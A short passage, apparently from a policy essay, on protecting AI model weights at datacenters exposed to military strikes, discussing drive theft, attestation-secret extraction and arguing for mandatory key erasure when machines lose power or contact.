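A strike could also lead to theft. When a server loses power, the decrypted weights in its memory fade within seconds or minutes at normal temperatures. The encrypted copies on its storage drives survive the power loss, and some drives will also survive a fire or a collapsed roof. For the next few days, the people on the site will be firefighters, police and soldiers. If drives are missing from a burnt rack, nobody will be able to tell whether they melted or were stolen.

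A thief could do little with those drives if the key has stayed in the United States. But a thief who extracted the attestation secrets from a damaged chip could later impersonate the machine. After a strike, the developer should therefore no longer trust any chip at the site, including those found intact.

Thiergart and colleagues make erasure optional, as one possible response when a chip detects tampering. At a site within missile range, it would be better to require erasure and to trigger it whenever a machine loses power or contact with home. False alarms would do little harm, because the developer could send the key again after checking what happened. The planned defences include more backup power, which would help customers during a blackout. But after a strike or a seizure, it would also keep machines without such a rule running, with the weights in memory, until the fuel ran out.
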